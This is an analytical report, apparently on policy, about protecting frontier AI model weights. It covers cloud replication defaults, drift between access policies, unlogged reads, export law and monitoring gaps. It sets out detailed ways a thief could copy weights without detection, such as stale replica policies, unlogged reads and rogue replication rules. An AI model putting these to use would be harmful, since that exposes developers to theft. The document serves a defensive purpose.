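On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns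 Over China-Backed Hackers*).

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair criticism of the rating's precision, since an outsider could miss both defences and weaknesses, but Anthropic's own documents support the general finding.

In February 2026, Anthropic described ASL-3, the security standard for its most capable models. The scale is Anthropic's own, and the number does not correspond to RAND's. The standard covers most attackers who do not work for a state. It excludes state hackers who can, for example, chain together previously unknown flaws. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as those who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access. This is a lower target than RAND's SL3, which is supposed to withstand insiders. An administrator who manages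 checkpoint storage would probably fall under the exclusion.

According to Faisal, Anthropic said in August that its security for these models was still not good enough against such attackers, and that no other frontier developer's was either.

The February document lists ten controls, and several bear directly on stored copies:

- technical rules that stop anyone writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter;
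- approval by a second employee before anyone gets access to weights;
- rejection of requests from unapproved network locations, even if the credentials are valid;
- limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights.

The second and third controls would have seriously hindered the LastPass intruder, who needed only one engineer's secrets and could use them from another machine. None of the ten mentions backups, snapshots or checkpoints by name. The storage rule should cover them if it recognises weights in every format the company uses, but it governs only where copies may be kept, so it does not limit how many copies people make inside the perimeter. Some controls may also have exceptions that outsiders cannot see, because Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten in its August risk report without identifying which, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk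 Report* (2026).

Many of the copies are on other companies' machines because Anthropic rents computing from cloud providers. In May 2025, it said that outside partners must have security controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval of access to models. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that weights can be no safer than the provider that hosts them. It also argues that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out its safety commitments, promised that the company could withstand corporate spies at its own providers, and that it probably could not. A senior Anthropic security manager commented on the post, but the post's author was unsure how to interpret the comment.

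The argument about the provider is sound as far as it goes. A provider's staff control the buildings and machines, so a weakness there can undo good security at the developer. It is harder to judge from outside whether Anthropic has broken its promise, because that depends on contracts and technical arrangements that are not public. Anthropic accepts that the exposure is growing. According to ai.rud.is, the reasons it gave in August included that it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies in maturity. It also said it had made other ways of copying a model's abilities harder, such as training a rival model on its answers, which gives thieves more reason to go for the weights.

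Rosen said the companies would need to cut systems off from outside networks and let fewer employees reach sensitive information, which could slow work on new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the government should require the companies to do more.

### Known leaks, and what silence can show

In 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a model circulating online was a version of one of the company's own, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks came from copies outside the developer's control,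 not from backups or disaster-recovery replicas.

These leaks became known because someone made the files public. A theft is much harder to notice if the thief keeps the weights private. Even if a file later surfaced, investigators might not be able to tell which copy it came from, because the copies are identical. Optimiser data would suggest a checkpoint, and a compressed format would suggest a copy made for serving users, but a thief can delete the optimiser data or compress the weights.

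A lab can't rule out theft just because no similar model has appeared. A spy agency has little reason to publish a model it has stolen. It could use the model in secret, or help its own country's developers learn from it, without producing anything that looked like a copy. Yet a security official at one AI lab was reportedly not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared, according to an insider's account that Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI relayed in The Washington Times (2024).

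Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public.

How reassuring it is to hear no reports of a theft therefore depends on who the thief would be. Suppose there was a 20% chance that criminals had stolen a developer's weights. Suppose also that, if they had, there was an 80% chance that the public would have heard about it, because criminals would probably try to sell or publish the weights. Hearing nothing would then lower the chance of a theft to just under 5%. If the chance of theft by a state was also 20%, but such a theft had only a 10% chance of becoming public, hearing nothing would lower the chance to about 18%.

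## What changes when a copy is replicated to another region?

When a cloud service copies a file to another region, most of the settings that protected the original are not copied with it. The owner has to set up access rules, an encryption key, monitoring and a deletion schedule again for the new copy, then keep the two sets of settings consistent. Deleting the original often leaves the replica in place.

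This applies to replication between two separate buckets, as in Amazon's S3. Microsoft and Google also offer storage in which a single account or bucket covers two regions. That avoids inconsistent settings, but anyone who gains control of the account or bucket can reach both copies.

### Copying a weight file from Virginia to Oregon

Suppose an AI developer keeps the 2 TB of weights for a finished model in an S3 bucket in Virginia and wants a replica in Oregon. An administrator first turns on versioning for both buckets, because AWS requires it for replication. S3 then keeps the old version of a file when someone overwrites or deletes it.

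The administrator then adds a replication rule to the Virginia bucket that specifies which files to copy and where to send them. The Oregon bucket can belong to the same AWS account or to another one. The rule takes effect immediately, but only for files that arrive afterwards. Copying weights already in the bucket requires a separate batch job, according to AWS's *Replicating objects within and across Regions*.

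S3 needs the customer's permission to read and copy the files. The administrator grants it through a role, a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. According to AWS's *Setting up permissions for live replication*, the role lets S3 list the Virginia bucket, read the files in it and write copies to Oregon. S3 does not need permission to read the copies. If another account owns the Oregon bucket, that account's administrator must also add a policy that lets the role write there.

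By default, S3 does not replicate weights that the developer has encrypted with Amazon's managed key service. The administrator has to opt in and choose a main key in the Oregon region, according to AWS's *Replicating encrypted objects (SSE-S3, SSE-KMS, DSSE-KMS, SSE-C)*. The role needs permission to decrypt with the Virginia key and encrypt with the Oregon key, so that S3 can re-encrypt the file on the way. S3 treats Amazon's multi-region keys as single-region keys. If the administrator enters an invalid key, S3 accepts the rule without an error and then fails to copy the files, so a developer that never checks could believe it has a second copy when it has none.

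When the customer sends the encryption key with each request, as LastPass used to do, S3 replicates files without any opt-in or extra permissions. The replica is encrypted with the same key as the original, so a thief with that key can use it on both copies.

By default in AWS, the account that owns the original also owns the replica, even when the replica is in another account's bucket. The administrator can transfer ownership to the destination account, which AWS suggests as a way to restrict access to the copies.

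S3 copies files in the background, so the replica lags behind the original. With an optional feature, S3 copies 99.99% of new files within 15 minutes. Without it, AWS gives a figure of 24 to 48 hours for copying between regions but doesn't guarantee it. The delay hardly matters for a finished model, which doesn't change, but a training run that saves a checkpoint every three hours could lose a day or two of checkpoints if a disaster destroyed them before S3 had copied any.

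An intruder who can create S3 replication rules and change the replication role's permissions could add a rule that makes S3 copy every new file to a bucket in the intruder's own account.

### What travels with the file

The table shows what S3 does by default, assuming the developer has set up replication as above but has not configured anything else in Oregon.

| Protection | Does it travel with the file? | What applies in Oregon by default |
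|---|---|---|
| Access list attached to the file | Yes, unless the destination account takes ownership | The same list, or one that names only the new owner |
| Access policy on the bucket | No | Only the bucket's owner has access |
| Encryption key and its policy | No | S3 skips files that use the managed key service |
| Network limits in the bucket policy | No | None |
| Logging of file reads | No, though one log can cover both regions | Off |
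| Threat detection on file reads | No | Off until someone turns it on in that region |
| Retention lock on the file | Yes, if the role may read it | The bucket's own default, if the file has no lock |
| Deletion schedule | No | None, so S3 keeps the file indefinitely |

The replica's network limits are weaker by default. If the Virginia policy accepts requests only from the developer's own network, and nobody adds the same condition in Oregon, a stolen credential with access to the replica will work from anywhere. AWS's *What does Amazon S3 replicate?* presents the separate bucket settings as a benefit because they let a customer configure the two buckets differently, and a developer may well want stricter rules for the replica.

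Monitoring is harder to check because its coverage depends on how the customer set it up. CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, records activity through "trails". A trail created on the AWS website covers every region the account has enabled, according to AWS's *Understanding multi-Region trails and opt-in Regions*. One created from the command line covers a single region by default, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail trails*. Neither records who reads files unless the customer turns that on and pays extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. A customer who saves money by logging reads from only the Virginia bucket will have no record of reads from the replica.

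GuardDuty, the service that raised the alerts at LastPass, must be set up separately in each region of each account. To monitor file reads, it needs S3 Protection, which covers only buckets in the same region, according to AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection*. Customers who turn on GuardDuty in a region for the first time now get S3 Protection automatically, but those already using GuardDuty there may have to add it. A developer could therefore have S3 Protection in a region it started using last month but not in the region where it has kept weights for years.

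AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Regions and endpoints* recommends turning GuardDuty on in every supported region, including unused ones. Even then, one type of alert about compromised credentials is unavailable in AWS's US government regions and in China. AWS also sells an automatic check that S3 Protection is on, but seven regions lacked it in January 2026, including those in Thailand, Malaysia and Taipei, according to AWS's *guardduty-s3-protection-enabled* (2026). Customers with replicas in those seven regions have to check some other way.

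### When the two policies drift apart

Suppose the developer hires a contractor in March to test the model. The contractor needs to download the weights from either region, so an administrator adds the contractor's user account to the bucket policy and the key policy in both Virginia and Oregon. When the contract ends in June, the administrator removes the contractor from both Virginia policies and confirms that a test download fails.

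S3 replicates files but not bucket policies, so the Oregon bucket's policy doesn't change. In September a thief copies the contractor's access key and requests the weights from that bucket. The bucket policy and the encryption key's policy both list the contractor, so S3 decrypts the file and sends the thief the same 2 TB that the administrator thought was out of reach.

Disabling the contractor's user account would have blocked access in both regions. That is the better fix when someone leaves, but this contractor may still have had other work to do for the developer. If the key policy in Oregon had allowed only the recovery staff to decrypt, the contractor could not have read the copy there, even with the outdated bucket policy in place.

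If an administrator withdraws access 20 times a year and remembers to do so in the second region 95% of the time, the chance of remembering all 20 times is 36%.

The access list attached to an individual file is less of a problem. S3 normally copies changes to this list, so withdrawing access from the original also withdraws it from the replica. According to AWS's *Changing the replica owner*, S3 stops copying these changes to new replicas once the destination account takes ownership. It discards the original list and gives the new owner full control. Users on the old list do not get access to the replica, but if the destination's administrators later add any of them, only those administrators can remove them.

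A developer can keep the two buckets' access policies the same by using one program to write both. But whoever controls that program controls access to both copies, which undoes much of the benefit of separating them. A program that can only read the policies and report differences is safer, although somebody still has to act on its reports.

### Replicas that outlive the original

Because S3 requires versioning for replication, an ordinary delete does not erase even the original. S3 adds a delete marker, which hides the file but leaves the old version in the bucket. To erase the file, someone has to delete that specific version. What happens to the replica depends on how the developer deletes the original and on the format of the replication rule:

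| Deletion in Virginia | Original | Replica in Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delete, current rule format | Hidden but recoverable | Still there and visible, unless the developer chose to replicate delete markers |
| Ordinary delete, older rule format, same account | Hidden but recoverable | Hidden but recoverable |
| Deletion of the specific version | Erased | Still there and visible |
| Expiry under a deletion schedule | Hidden, then erased if the schedule also covers old versions | Still there and visible |

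None of these erases the replica. AWS's *Configuring replication for buckets in different accounts* explains that deletions of specific versions are not copied, to protect data from malicious deletion. This is a good reason, since an intruder who erases everything in Virginia leaves the copy in Oregon intact. But S3 cannot distinguish a malicious deletion from a developer deleting an old checkpoint, so the replica also keeps weights that the developer thinks it has destroyed.

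The 13-week training run described earlier produced 728 checkpoints of 14 TB each, of which the developer wanted to keep 16. If S3 replicates them all and the developer erases the other 712 only in Virginia, all 728 remain in Oregon, about 45 times as much data as in Virginia. The developer would probably notice that on the storage bill, but a single forgotten 2 TB copy of a finished model could easily go unnoticed.

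The solution is to give the Oregon bucket its own deletion schedule. The schedule should leave enough time to notice a malicious deletion in Virginia, since erasing replicas after a day would remove most of their value as backups. A retention lock, which blocks deletion until a set date, helps protect the replica from deletion by an intruder but may also prevent the developer from erasing unwanted weights before that date.

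Changing where replicas are sent can leave old copies behind. If the developer changes the rule to send files to Ohio instead of Oregon, S3 does not remove the copies already in Oregon, and AWS notes that it does not send those files again. The developer would have to run a batch job to copy the existing files to Ohio, then delete the Oregon copies itself. S3 does not pass replicas on to a third bucket by default, so a single rule cannot start a chain of copies.

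Google's replication between two buckets works in much the same way. According to Google Cloud's *Use cross-bucket replication*, it does not copy deletions, deletion schedules, or the original file's creation time. A schedule that deletes files after 90 days would probably count from the replica's arrival, so an old checkpoint could remain well past the date the developer intended.

### One set of controls for two regions

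In Microsoft's Azure, a customer with a storage account in one region can have its contents copied to a second. Microsoft says the first region determines the second and the customer cannot change the pairing. A customer that objects to the second location has to choose a different first region or arrange the copying itself. The replica is usually less than 15 minutes behind, though Microsoft does not guarantee this.

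In the basic version, nobody can read the second copy until the customer fails over to it, making the second region take over from the first. Until then, the copy doesn't give a thief another place to read the data. Customers who want to keep reading during an outage can pay for a readable secondary copy, which has its own address, formed by adding "-secondary" to the account's name. The same access keys work at both addresses, so changing a stolen key protects both copies. In the S3 example, the administrator had to remember to secure the Oregon copy separately.

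An emergency failover leaves the data less protected than before. Microsoft deletes the copy in the original region and keeps the data in one location until the customer turns replication between regions back on and the service finishes copying. To protect against deletion, Microsoft recommends keeping deleted files recoverable for a time or copying files to a separate storage account in another region.

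In Google's dual-region storage, a single bucket spans both regions. The service copies files between them in the background, according to Google Cloud's *Bucket locations*. Compton explained in *Why does Google Cloud Storage need Turbo Replication?* that the service tracks the bucket's current state and supplies files from either region as needed. A faster option is designed to copy new files within 15 minutes. The bucket has one access policy, so removing the contractor from it once would remove their access in both regions.

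Both designs protect well against a fire, and they suit customers who are more likely to forget a setting than to have an administrator's credentials stolen. But an intruder who takes over the administrator's account can delete the data in both regions at once.

### Should the replica have its own account?

The main argument for keeping replicas in a separate account is that no single administrator can destroy every copy. Suppose the Virginia and Oregon buckets belong to one AWS account and an intruder steals an administrator's credentials. The intruder can erase both the originals and the replicas, and schedule both main keys for deletion. Using a different key in Oregon doesn't help much, because the same administrator can usually change that key's policy too.

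If the Oregon bucket and its key belong instead to a second account with different administrators, the intruder can still erase everything in Virginia and turn off the replication rule. They can also overwrite the weights with random data, which S3 will copy to Oregon. But the replication role only lets them add new versions or hide old ones in Oregon. The earlier versions survive, and the second account's administrators can recover them.

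Some settings weaken this separation. Two of AWS's example policies for the destination bucket let the source account's role change the bucket's versioning setting. A third example, for transferring ownership, omits this permission, so replication apparently does not need it. A retention lock set on a file in Virginia also carries over to the other account's copy in Oregon and replaces the default period there, so whoever controls the source can give new files a shorter lock than the destination's administrators intended.

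A separate account does not stop the intruder from stealing the weights in Virginia. It also creates a second place to steal them from, with its own administrators, policies, keys and monitoring. To calculate the trade-off, let *p* be the chance that an intruder takes over the production account in a given year, and *q* the chance that one takes over the second account. Assume that these events are independent and that an intruder in either account can read and delete everything in it.

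| | One account | Separate accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone can steal a copy | *p* | *p* + *q* − *pq* |
| Chance that someone can destroy both copies | *p* | *pq* |

If each account has an independent 2% chance of being compromised, keeping the replica in a separate account cuts the risk of losing all the data from 2% to 0.04% but raises the risk of theft from 2% to 3.96%. Because both risks change by the same amount, separation is worthwhile only if losing all the data would do more harm than having it stolen.

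The result changes if the second account is harder to break into, which is possible because few people need it and none of them needs it every day. If *q* is 0.2%, the risk of theft rises only to about 2.2%, and separation is worthwhile unless theft would be more than about ten times as harmful as loss. If nobody looks after the second account and *q* rises to 10%, the risk of theft reaches 11.8%, and separation is worthwhile only if loss would be more than five times as harmful as theft.

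The assumption that the two copies face independent risks is the weakest, as it was for LastPass's four key holders. If one engineer administers both accounts from the same laptop, an intruder on that laptop can steal or destroy both copies, and the developer has paid for two sets of controls but gets little protection from either.

The bookseller should put its backup in a separate account, even if that account is no more secure than the main one. Losing every record of its orders could close the business, while the theft of its customer list would be bad but survivable.

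Theft of a finished frontier model's weights is probably worse than their loss, because the developer can retrain a lost model at great expense but can't take back a stolen one. A separate account is still worthwhile if it is much harder to break into than the production account. An ordinary second account, run by the same busy staff with the same habits, would probably do more harm than good.

Checkpoints from an unfinished training run fall in between. They may be the only copies of the model, so an intruder who deletes them all could destroy months of work. But the developer needs only the latest few to recover, and replicating older ones adds to the risk of theft while doing little to reduce the risk of loss.

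## Which laws and inspections apply to a copy held abroad?

If the developer in the earlier example keeps its replica in Oregon, the same federal law covers both copies. If the replica is in London, a British court can order whoever stores it to hand it over, and British police with a warrant can enter the building and take the machines. Technicians hired in Britain maintain the hardware, and US officials can inspect it only if the British government or the site's owner lets them in.

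These changes do not always happen together. The London data centre could belong to an American company that must obey US courts, while the company's British staff control the doors and no government checks how well the site protects model weights.

### A stored copy and a working copy

If the developer encrypts the weights before sending them to London and keeps the only key in Virginia, anyone who takes the disks or orders the cloud provider to produce the file gets only ciphertext. They have to go to the developer for the key. The replica is still useful in a disaster, because the developer can send the key when it needs to run the model there.

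If the developer wants to serve British customers from London, it has to keep the weights decrypted there for as long as the service runs, because the GPUs need readable weights in memory. Some processors can encrypt their memory, but researchers have defeated several of these protections on machines they had physical access to.

| Event in London | Encrypted replica, key in Virginia | Copy serving users |
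|---|---|---|
| Order to the cloud provider | Provider can hand over only ciphertext | Provider may be able to hand over the weights, depending on who controls decryption |
| Someone takes the disks | Ciphertext | Ciphertext, if the developer encrypts the disks |
| Someone gets into the running machines | No readable weights there | Weights may be readable in memory |
| Order to the developer's local staff | They cannot decrypt without help from Virginia | They may be able to decrypt |

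US export law similarly does not count storing controlled software or technology abroad as an export if the owner encrypts it from end to end to a federal standard, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not deliberately store it in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted replica in London without a licence even if a working copy there needed one. Replication through Amazon's managed key service would probably not qualify, because Amazon decrypts the file and encrypts it again on the way.

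### Demands from two governments

The 2018 CLOUD Act requires cloud and communications providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. The Act settled a dispute in which Microsoft had refused to hand over emails held in Dublin. Investigators still need the usual legal authority, generally a judge's warrant for stored content. The Act does not require a provider to decrypt data it cannot read.

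Weights stored in London with an American provider are therefore still within reach of US investigators. This matters mainly to foreign developers, such as a French or Korean company that rents storage from Amazon, because investigators can approach an American developer directly at home.

British law also applies to the same copy. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, with a judge's approval, a minister can order a communications company to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied, and the company may not reveal the order. A law from 2000 lets the authorities require a person who holds a key to disclose it or produce the readable data, and refusing is a crime.

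In February 2025, newspapers reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple had offered an option in which only customers held the keys, so Apple could not read their files. That month it stopped offering the option in Britain. A developer that keeps its own keys outside the country is in a stronger position than Apple's British customers, because it does not depend on its provider to keep offering a particular kind of encryption. But if the developer has an office in London, the government can also serve it with an order there.

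A replica in London could be subject to both a US warrant served on the provider's headquarters and a British order served on its local subsidiary. An agreement between the two countries, in force since October 2022, lets each send orders directly to the other's providers. It covers investigations of serious crime, so it would not resolve most disputes over a company's model weights. If the United States required a licence to export the model, obeying a British order to decrypt it could break US law.

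There is no public example of a government using these powers to obtain a frontier model's weights. Secrecy rules would hide some cases, so this is weak evidence that it has never happened.

### The US licence for model weights

For a short time, US regulations treated the weights themselves as a controlled export. In January 2025, the last month of the Biden administration, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a category called 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models whose weights the developer has not published. The framework was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

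The category covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This exemption made sense because a thief or a foreign buyer could download the better model instead.

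The bureau argued that sending advanced models abroad made theft more likely, even to a vetted recipient in an allied country with good export controls. It did not estimate how much more likely. But it accepted that American developers might have to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, so the framework required a licence instead of banning foreign copies, with exemptions for some countries and a presumption of refusal for others, such as China. Officials deciding on a licence would consider the country, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient had agreed to. The aim was to have the best American models stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions".

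Foreign data centres could apply for advance approval, which came with security obligations. According to Hogan Lovells (2025), the baseline obligations were due to start on 15 January 2026, eight months after most of the framework was due to take effect. A White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listed security standards for weights among the framework's main measures.

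Cloud providers were also supposed to ask some customers whether they meant to export a model's weights. This applied when the customer was based outside a short list of trusted countries and was renting computing to train a model large enough to fall under 4E091. ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* explains that weights are digital, so they can easily be moved to a country for which an export licence is required.

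Nobody ever had to comply with these requirements. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of them were to begin, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce them, but it had not yet repealed them. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, noted that they were still in the Code of Federal Regulations. A developer reading the code in that period would have found a licence requirement for its weights that the government had said it would not enforce.

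The formal repeal on 19 November 2026 removed category 4E091 but kept some of the framework's provisions on chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### What applies in late 2026

US export controls now have no category specifically for model weights, so American developers are freer to place copies abroad than they would have been under the 2025 framework. However, the government has shown that it can restrict a particular model almost overnight.

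On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of its Mythos and Fable models. Access by any foreign person counted as an export, even if that person was an Anthropic employee in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials had reportedly heard that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown security flaws. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it switched the models off for everyone. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June.

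Lawyers at Mayer Brown doubted that the letter had a firm legal basis. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and it had held in published opinions since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The restrictions ended after 18 days, leaving the main legal questions open.

A letter like this could disrupt a recovery plan. While it was in force, a developer would have needed a licence to send a newer version of the model to a foreign replica or to move an existing replica from one foreign country to another. The developer could probably still have brought a copy home, since export controls apply to what leaves the country. But if its only recovery site had been abroad, it might have been unable to run the model there legally.

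The regulation that repealed 4E091, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is mostly about chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of a standard measure of processing performance, or a few hundred of Nvidia's recent processors. According to Morrison Foerster, it can apply to several sites together if they share work and replicate data as a unit.

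This may make it harder for a Chinese company to train a large model in a rented data centre, but it does much less to stop the company from running a stolen model. The trillion-weight model described earlier needs only 11 GPUs for a single copy, well under the threshold.

### The Gulf data centres

The United Arab Emirates is building some of the largest AI data centres outside the United States and China, so the terms on which it gets American chips may affect where copies of weights end up. The UAE and the United States agreed a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements. The department did not specify those requirements in its announcement.

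The current regulation, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), has been in force since 10 July. It lets Emirati government agencies and a list of approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. The list includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four other American companies, along with their subsidiaries. G42 and its affiliate Core42 are also on it, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise. By then they must either become American companies or apply to stay on the list.

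The regulation sets no conditions on storing model weights or on security inside a data centre. It makes it easier for the listed American companies to import security equipment, such as thermal cameras, but does not require them to install any. The bureau keeps an export control officer in the Emirates, who works with local authorities to stop traders diverting American goods. An officer can confirm that chips are still in the building without learning whether someone has copied a file from them.

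The unpublished terms may be much stricter. The 2025 approvals refer to security requirements, and individual companies may have promised more in contracts or licences. An outsider therefore cannot conclude that weights in the Emirates are badly protected, or that American officials have made sure they are well protected.

### Do some countries monitor less closely?

People sometimes argue that a copy in a foreign region is easier to steal because monitoring there is weaker. Weaker monitoring could mean that the provider offers fewer detection tools, that companies have less of a duty to report a theft, that independent auditors visit less often, or that employers cannot check local staff as thoroughly. Northern Virginia, Malaysia and the Emirates make a useful comparison, although the public evidence is uneven.

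The clearest difference is in the tools AWS provides. In January 2026, Malaysia was one of seven regions without the automatic check that file reads are being monitored, while Virginia had it. The missing check mainly affects customers who forget to verify the monitoring themselves.

Since June 2025, companies in Malaysia have had to report serious breaches of personal data within 72 hours. Operators of designated critical infrastructure there must make an initial report of a cyber incident within six hours. The Emirates' federal data protection law also requires companies to report breaches of personal data. But model weights are not personal data, so the theft of a model might trigger none of these duties unless the site counted as critical infrastructure.

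Virginia's breach law has the same limitation. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, does mention stolen weights, but developers have to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within about five days. The Californian and European duties depend on the developer and where it does business, so moving a replica from Virginia to Malaysia would not change them.

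Independent audits are harder to compare. Large cloud providers hire auditors to test their controls and publish lists of the regions covered, but they usually show the detailed reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential. Auditors also sample, so a clean report on a region does not mean they inspected every building there. The audits are useful evidence of routine good practice but weaker evidence that a site could resist a foreign intelligence service.

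There is even less evidence on staff. AWS runs criminal background checks as far as local law permits, so the checks can differ between countries under the same policy. It does not publish how they differ, or how many people at each site can reach machines that hold customers' data. Even a clean criminal record would reveal little about pressure from a host government.

In its November regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security named Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning the risk that chips end up with the wrong buyers. That risk may reflect weak customs checks or complicated company ownership, and neither is evidence of how quickly a data centre would notice someone copying weights.

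There is a good case that the country matters less than the provider. A large cloud company uses much the same hardware, software and central security team in every region. AWS, for example, designed its main servers so that its staff cannot log in to a customer's running machine, whether in Virginia or Malaysia. In August 2026, Anthropic worried that security varied between its computing providers. A new American provider with a small security team could easily be a worse place for a replica than a long-established company's site in Kuala Lumpur.

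A foreign site can also face stricter rules than a domestic one. Under the January 2025 framework, a developer would have had to satisfy the government about security before sending its best models' weights to many foreign data centres. It could have stored them in Texas without government approval, because export controls do not cover domestic storage.

Even under uniform controls, local technicians handle the hardware and the provider has to obey local courts. The most useful way to compare sites would be to measure how quickly each detects a staged theft, but no major provider publishes such results by region. Until one does, a developer can avoid relying on a foreign site's monitoring by keeping the replica there encrypted and the key at home. It cannot do this for a copy that serves users, so the choice of provider and country matters much more for those copies.

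## Would anyone notice a backup being copied out?

Under default settings, a thief with a valid credential can download a backup from any of the three largest cloud providers, and the owner's logs will not show which files the thief took. Amazon, Microsoft and Google record administrative changes automatically, but customers have to turn on read logging themselves. Even then, a theft can look much like a restore in the logs.

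Hardly anyone needs to read a backup between disasters, so an unplanned read is more suspicious there than in a busy database.

### What a cloud provider records

Suppose a thief has an access key and wants the 2 TB of weights in the developer's Oregon bucket. If the key lacks permission and the thief changes the bucket's policy to grant it, CloudTrail records the change by default as an administrative event. If the key already has permission, the thief can simply read the file, and CloudTrail does not record reads by default. According to AWS, it also does not record by default when someone reads a disk snapshot block by block through Amazon's programming interface, so a thief could copy a forgotten checkpoint from a snapshot without leaving a CloudTrail record of the read.

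The other two providers also leave most reads unlogged by default. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* explains that read logs are off for most services because they can be very large. Microsoft's activity log does not usually include reads, and Microsoft collects more detailed logs only after the customer sets this up.

| Provider | Administrative changes | Reads of stored files |
|---|---|---|
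| AWS | On; free to search for 90 days | Off by default; the customer decides how long to keep the log |
| Google Cloud | On; kept for 400 days | Off by default; kept for 30 days unless the customer picks another period, up to ten years |
| Microsoft Azure | On; kept for 90 days | Off by default; the customer decides where to send the log |

Cost is a poor reason not to log reads of a backup. AWS charges 10 cents per 100,000 recorded reads, plus storage for the log. A program that downloads 2 TB in 64 MB pieces makes about 31,000 requests, so logging the whole theft would cost about three cents. A busy service with ten billion reads a month would pay $10,000, but customers can choose which buckets to log. AWS's security guideline *WKLD.07* recommends logging every bucket that holds sensitive data.

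Without a read log, copying a backup may still leave an indirect trace. If the bucket uses Amazon's managed key service, CloudTrail by default records each request to decrypt a data key. But a cost-saving option lets S3 reuse one key for many files, so the entries no longer identify each file.

According to AWS, GuardDuty's S3 Protection can examine reads even when the customer keeps no read log. A customer could therefore get an alert about a suspicious download but have no way to look up what else the thief read.

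### Why a theft looks like a restore

A good restore test starts a new server, logs in with a credential that nobody has used for months and reads the entire backup, and a thief with that credential does the same. Recovery from a real disaster looks even more suspicious, because staff may be restoring to another region in the middle of the night. The alarms would then all go off at once, when nobody has time to investigate them.

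Routine automated work also causes false alarms. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that scores activity by how far it departs from a user's normal behaviour. Its initial false-positive rate was 6.7%. Legitimate travel caused about 38% of the false alarms, automated software deployment 31%, and administrators' after-hours maintenance 21%.

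The researchers reduced the rate to 4.1%, partly by scoring automated programs under separate rules and letting administrators declare maintenance periods in advance. Both changes are reasonable, but they could help a thief who has stolen a backup program's credential or who copies files during a declared period.

If the 4.1% rate applied to 10,000 legitimate requests a day, staff would get 410 false alarms daily. The Oregon replica should produce far fewer. Suppose the developer runs four planned restore tests a year, and twice a year an engineer opens a file there without telling anyone. With a 2% annual chance of theft, only about one unplanned read in a hundred would be a theft. Staff could still investigate every unplanned read, since there are only about two a year and the first step is to ask the engineer. At 410 false alarms a day, the same risk would mean one theft for every 7.5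 million false alarms.

This advantage disappears if routine programs keep reading the copy. Some backup programs reread their files to check for damage, and a training run may reload its latest checkpoint several times a day. Older checkpoints and distant replicas are easier to monitor. If a program needs to read them regularly, the developer can give it its own credential so that its reads can be told apart from anyone else's.

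### How long it takes to copy a model

The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, which takes 160,000 seconds at 100 megabits a second. The intruder at LastPass copied data over 34 days, so the last row of the table shows the average speed at which a download would take that long.

| | Compressed weights (0.5 TB) | Finished weights (2 TB) | Full checkpoint (14 TB) |
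|---|---|---|---|
| Time at 100 Mbit/s | 11 hours | 44 hours | 13 days |
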